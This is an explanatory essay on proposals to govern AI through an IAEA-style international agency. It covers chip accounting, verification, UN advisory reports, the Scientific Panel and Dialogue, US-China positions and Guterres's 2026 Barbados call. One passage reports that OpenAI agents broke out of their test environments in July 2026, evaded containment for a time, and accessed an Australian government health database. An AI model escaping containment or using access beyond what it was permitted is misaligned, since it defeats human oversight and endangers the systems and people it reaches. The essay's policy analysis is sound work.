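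In Belfield's scheme, manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identity and report each transfer to a registry. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible. Auditors would make random checks at suppliers and data centres. They could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the response, which takes longer if the chip has been moved far away. Accounting can detect a stolen chip because it is missing from where it should be, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place.

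Counting chips does not show what people are doing with them. The same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, whereas uranium enriched to 60% is already far beyond what ordinary power reactors need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) addresses this with a framework, adapted from the IAEA's, that divides verification into smaller goals. To protect secrets, some tests would ideally report only whether a developer had complied. Because no test is perfect, inspectors would give a probability, such as 90%, that the developer had kept the rules.

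Chips are also smuggled. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites "substantial evidence" that high-end hardware moved illicitly after the United States restricted exports, though Belfield, writing in September 2024, considered the smuggling relatively small. Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive and leave no residue like the uranium traces in Iran. However, a large data centre in operation needs a power supply that is hard to conceal.

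The approach assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute concentrated in a few places. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Chip controls also come too late once someone has trained and published a model, so they are much better suited to controlling the development of the most powerful models than the spread of existing ones.

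### The case against a single agency

In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the search for a single institution had "faded". Its paper lists four tasks for AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. These tasks need bodies with different members. Nearly every country has a stake in sharing the benefits, for example, but strict security rules may be possible only among a few governments that trust one another. Companies would have to take part in some bodies but not others.

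The paper therefore predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, like those that deal with climate change. AI has uses in almost every field, so existing agencies could write many of the rules. The World Health Organization could cover AI in medicine and ICAO could cover aviation, while the IAEA has already begun work on AI in the nuclear field.

The paper also argues against the IAEA model on political grounds. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear weapons because each could destroy the other. The United States and China have no comparable shared fear of AI, and they are racing to dominate it. A treaty and a universal agency therefore looked unlikely, "at least in the short term".

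The political argument is stronger than the argument about different tasks. An inspectorate could still be one of many AI institutions, and a panel of scientists or a medical regulator would not check whether a company was training a dangerous model. The Carnegie paper also acknowledges that overlapping institutions leave gaps and let governments choose whichever forum suits them.

Nuclear history supports the political argument. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and gained from stopping other countries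 from acquiring nuclear weapons. On this reading, governments will not agree on AI inspections while one of them expects to win the AI race.

Papers from 2026 add doubts about enforcement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that verification by bodies such as the IAEA is indispensable but warns that agreements remain hard to enforce when geopolitical tensions are high. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses Iran to show that consequences can come decades after inspectors find a breach. Such a delay would be worse for AI, because a model can be obsolete within a year or two. The same paper warns that carelessly copying the IAEA would transfer the institution "without its epistemic foundation". An AI agency would lack that foundation unless its inspectors had something they could measure as reliably as plutonium.

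### The case for one

Belfield sets out the most detailed case for an International AI Agency and answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons. He replies that tests of advanced models will produce evidence that can settle the matter. The second is that AI is intangible software, and he answers that training it takes huge and visible facilities. The third is that the IAEA is a failure. He says that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance.

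His answer about software is convincing for training but not for models that have been stolen or published. His answer about the danger is weaker, because governments can agree that a risk is real and still want to develop AI first. He wrote about the IAEA's record before inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed sites.

Belfield would build the agency gradually. National AI safety institutes would test new models and share their results, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would first check compliance through documents and remote monitoring, and only later send auditors into data centres. To protect trade secrets, these auditors might inspect only randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. The agency would also promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

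Belfield would give countries a strong reason to join by adding a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. Since chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not just stockpile them and leave. The agreement would need only a handful of producing countries, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He admits that it could seem as unfair as the NPT, because it would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not.

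Others share his confidence in inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the "strongest precedents" for binding AI rules. Chemical inspectors already visit commercial plants, which partly answers the worry about private companies. Hatz also cites Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, provided that inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

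Hatz accepts that most of the literature stresses the IAEA's limits as a model, but she argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, shows which policies will not work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Guterres's 2023 remarks had this last effect. But this defence does not show that an AI agency would work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found none of them to be a perfect model for AI.

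Belfield's version also conflicts with what Guterres wanted. Guterres told the Security Council that governing AI "requires a universal approach" and that the UN was the ideal place for it. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely, because China objects to American chip controls and the allies fear Chinese espionage. Such an agency could have real power over chips, but it would not inspect China, one of the two leading AI powers. A UN agency could include both China and the United States if both consented.

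## From an agency to a panel and a forum

On 26 October 2023, four months after he first backed the idea of an AI agency, Guterres convened a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to consider the question for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies and civil society and served in a personal capacity.

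The advisory body's terms of reference asked it to consider the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. Guterres did not mention this when he presented the group to reporters. According to the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways that AI could help the UN meet its development goals. He declined to go into "doomsday scenarios". The group's advice would feed into talks on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments planned to adopt in September 2024. This schedule favoured ideas that governments could approve more quickly than a new agency with its own treaty.

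### Why the experts did not recommend an agency

The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and then consulted widely, including more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on particular subjects. It released its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. The report makes seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
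- a policy dialogue on AI governance, meeting twice a year
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and others compare AI standards
- a network of centres that train officials and researchers and share compute with them
- a global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford the necessary resources
- a global framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

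None of these would give the UN power to inspect or punish anyone. They mainly respond to the fact that most countries had no part in the discussion. The Advisory Body found that, of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

The members explained their decision on an agency in the passage about the AI office. They wrote that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency that could monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules, and that governments had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". That reluctance is political and does not show that an agency is unnecessary. The members also said they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Their report represents a majority consensus, so some members may have wanted to go further.

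They returned to the subject in a closing passage headed "An international AI agency?". They thought the IAEA a poor fit for much the same reasons as other critics, and added that weaponised AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. As a model for sharing resources, they preferred CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries pool money, talent and equipment.

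They also suggested a model of compliance that Guterres had not named in 2023, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty. Its members review one another, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. An AI body of this kind could start sooner than an inspectorate, though a bad reputation may not deter a government that expects a large military or economic advantage from AI.

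### When they would think again

The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency for good. If the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated", its members wrote, governments might have to consider an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They gave three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state
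- signs of "superintelligence", which they said the systems of 2024 did not show

They wrote that an agency could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace, investigate reports of misuse, verify that states and others met their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. Guterres's own list of July 2023 did not mention investigating incidents or verifying compliance, so his experts described a stronger agency than he had, though they advised against creating it yet.

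The thresholds are hard to reconcile with a warning in the same passage that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge. Even the IAEA took years to set up, so governments that start negotiating only when an uncontrollable system looks likely may still be negotiating when it arrives. To address this, the Advisory Body proposed a "watching brief", under which experts would look out for such developments and the new scientific panel could commission research on the question.

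On a plain reading, events have since crossed the threshold about control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, and for a time their developer failed to contain them. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Advisory Body asked only for the "prospect" of a system that nobody could contain, which is a lower bar than proof that one exists. The breakout may therefore meet the threshold even if engineers can fix weak test environments. The condition about untraceable systems does not apply to either case, since people could name the company responsible.

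### What governments created instead

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on governing it, but they did not agree to create an agency.

Member states then took eleven months to settle how the two bodies would work. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel reports each year to the Dialogue. The Dialogue was to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, half as often as the Advisory Body had recommended. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, Guterres called the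 decision "a significant step forward". The General Assembly held a launch meeting for the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. Klare reported that delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses.

Neither body has the powers for which people usually cite the IAEA:

| Function | IAEA | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Yes, including measurements and samples that its own inspectors take | Yes, this is its main task | Discusses the Panel's reports |
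| Setting standards | Yes, for nuclear safety | No | No, but governments can discuss common rules |
| Inspecting | Yes, where a state has consented | No | No |
| Enforcing | Very little; it can withdraw assistance and report a state to the Security Council | No | No |

The IAEA and the Panel both assess evidence, but only the IAEA can send inspectors to collect it. AI companies don't have to open their records to the Panel, so its members must rely on published research and whatever companies and governments choose to share.

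Of the three models that Guterres named in July 2023, the Panel is closest to the IPCC. The Advisory Body cited the IPCC as a precedent. It also cited a nuclear precedent, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, a committee of scientists that assesses research on radiation. The Advisory Body hoped that the Panel would inform the Dialogue as the IPCC informs the UN's climate conferences. Those conferences have produced treaties, but GDN Online reported that the first Dialogue was not meant to produce one.

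### Whether he dropped the IAEA model

Guterres did not mention the IAEA model when he launched the Advisory Body, when the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, when he nominated the Panel's members, when they first met or when they published their first report. These were natural occasions to propose an agency as the next step, but he did not reject the idea on them either.

He did not explain this silence, but his position in 2023 suggests a reason. He had said he would favour an agency if Member States took the initiative, but they took a different initiative. His own experts had also advised against an agency for the time being. If he had kept asking for one, he would have had to treat the Panel and the Dialogue as second best while persuading governments to support them.

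### The Panel and the Dialogue at work

In February 2026 Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 people for the Panel, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. Their fields included machine learning, cybersecurity, public health and human rights. He told reporters that the Panel would help the world separate "science from slop", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

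In the first question, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting pointed out that the General Assembly had told Guterres to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", and that the UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the Dialogue. Guterres answered that he would find funding and that Member States would pay what they owed. When another reporter asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said, "Obligations are obligations." Three existing UN bodies supply the Panel's staff: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. An inspectorate would need much more than this, which gives some support to the Advisory Body's remark about an expensive new organization.

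The Panel held its first meeting online in March 2026. Guterres told its members that they were independent of every government, every company and the UN itself. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him contrasting them with the Advisory Body: "Their work was policy-oriented. Yours is scientific." This should make the Panel's findings harder to dismiss as politics. But whether to create an agency is a policy question, and the Advisory Body, which he had asked to consider it, had finished its work.

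The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, though UNRIC dates it to June. The Panel's co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, presented it. The Panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with what AI could do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres concluded that the further AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have. He told governments "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

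The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. UNRIC also quotes him as saying that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. ICAO's standards work this way for aircraft. A plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because both countries apply the same rules. By the summer of 2026, then, his practical suggestions were closer to aviation standards than to nuclear inspection.

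Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In addition to its annual report, the Panel published a short paper in September describing the breakout of OpenAI's agents, and another in November on helping countries to test AI in their own languages.

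### The United States and China

Whether any of this becomes an agency depends most on the United States and China. They have the leading AI companies, and either could veto Security Council action against a country that broke the agency's rules.

The United States has openly opposed the idea. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Klare. The United States argued that too much regulation could hold back innovation and concentrate power even further, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. This position would rule out even an agency with modest powers if those powers were binding.

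China told the same meeting that it wanted a global consensus on how to govern AI. Two months earlier it had proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. But supporting global governance in general does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and China gives up little by doing so while the United States blocks any binding scheme.

A year later, the dangers had become more concrete, but the two positions had hardly changed. On 23 September 2026 France, as Council president, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".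 China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

The 2026 wording is slightly milder because it allows for talks between governments. The two countries also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that month. This suggests that they can cooperate where both see an immediate danger, but they did so directly rather than through a UN body. Other governments had meanwhile begun to pay attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate at the General Assembly, up from five four years earlier.

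### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026, with less than six weeks left in office, Guterres asked governments for more than a panel and a forum. He was speaking at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. He called on Member States to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

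His proposal covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models. It also includes help for countries that cannot implement these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another.

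Guterres's statements differ on how firm the deadline is. Speaking to reporters at the end of the summit, he asked Member States to "begin discussions on" a framework, according to allAfrica. Beginning discussions within a year would be easy, since the Dialogue already meets annually, but finishing a framework in that time would be much harder. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should be "working toward" one, and he presented the Panel and the Dialogue as the means of doing so.

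The Barbados call revives part of the 2023 idea. In July 2023 Guterres wanted a new UN entity to run internationally agreed monitoring. Independent oversight of advanced models would also have someone outside the companies check their work, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do. In both years he also combined controlling the risks with helping poorer countries, much as the IAEA combines safeguards with technical assistance.

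But in 2026 Guterres asked for a framework and left open who would oversee AI. National safety institutes could test models and share their results, the Panel could receive new powers, or governments could create an agency after all. Under any of these options, an outside evaluator would need access to an unreleased model to test it, and if the company refused, only a government could compel it to grant access. For most of the leading models, that would be the American or Chinese government.

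He was also more direct than in 2023, when he had left the initiative to Member States. He now called on them to act and gave them a date. The oversight he described was also narrower, covering advanced models, whereas the entity discussed in July 2023 was to deal with AI in general. This narrower scope was closer to OpenAI's original proposal.

Guterres still made the nuclear comparison, but only in passing. According to Xinhua, he told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account". He wanted AI companies to be held to account too. The IAEA is an odd example of this, since its safeguards agreements bind states rather than companies.

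Other speakers in Barbados suggested ways to put pressure on companies without waiting for the United States or China. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said companies should have to give buyers a "kill switch" as a condition of sale, so that buyers' access to a model could be cut off in an emergency. Such conditions resemble closing airspace to unsafe airlines. They would work best for large markets such as the European Union, because a company could stop selling in a small country that demanded too much.

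A binding global framework is unlikely. The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. In September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development that month, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue, and American regulators seemed unlikely to intervene.

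### The nuclear model after Guterres

Others made the nuclear comparison while Guterres did not. On 16 September 2026 a diplomat running to succeed him called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She also warned that a third world war would involve AI, as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported. Her demand is broader than a call for an agency, because nuclear regulation includes not only the IAEA but also the NPT, export controls and test bans, any of which a government could copy for AI without creating an inspectorate.

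Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and that Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the Barbados summit had heeded it. Mottley also said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep such models under human control. OpenAI's leaders had proposed their agency for the same purpose in 2023, though controlling such models does not by itself require an agency.

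Guterres said in Barbados that he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".
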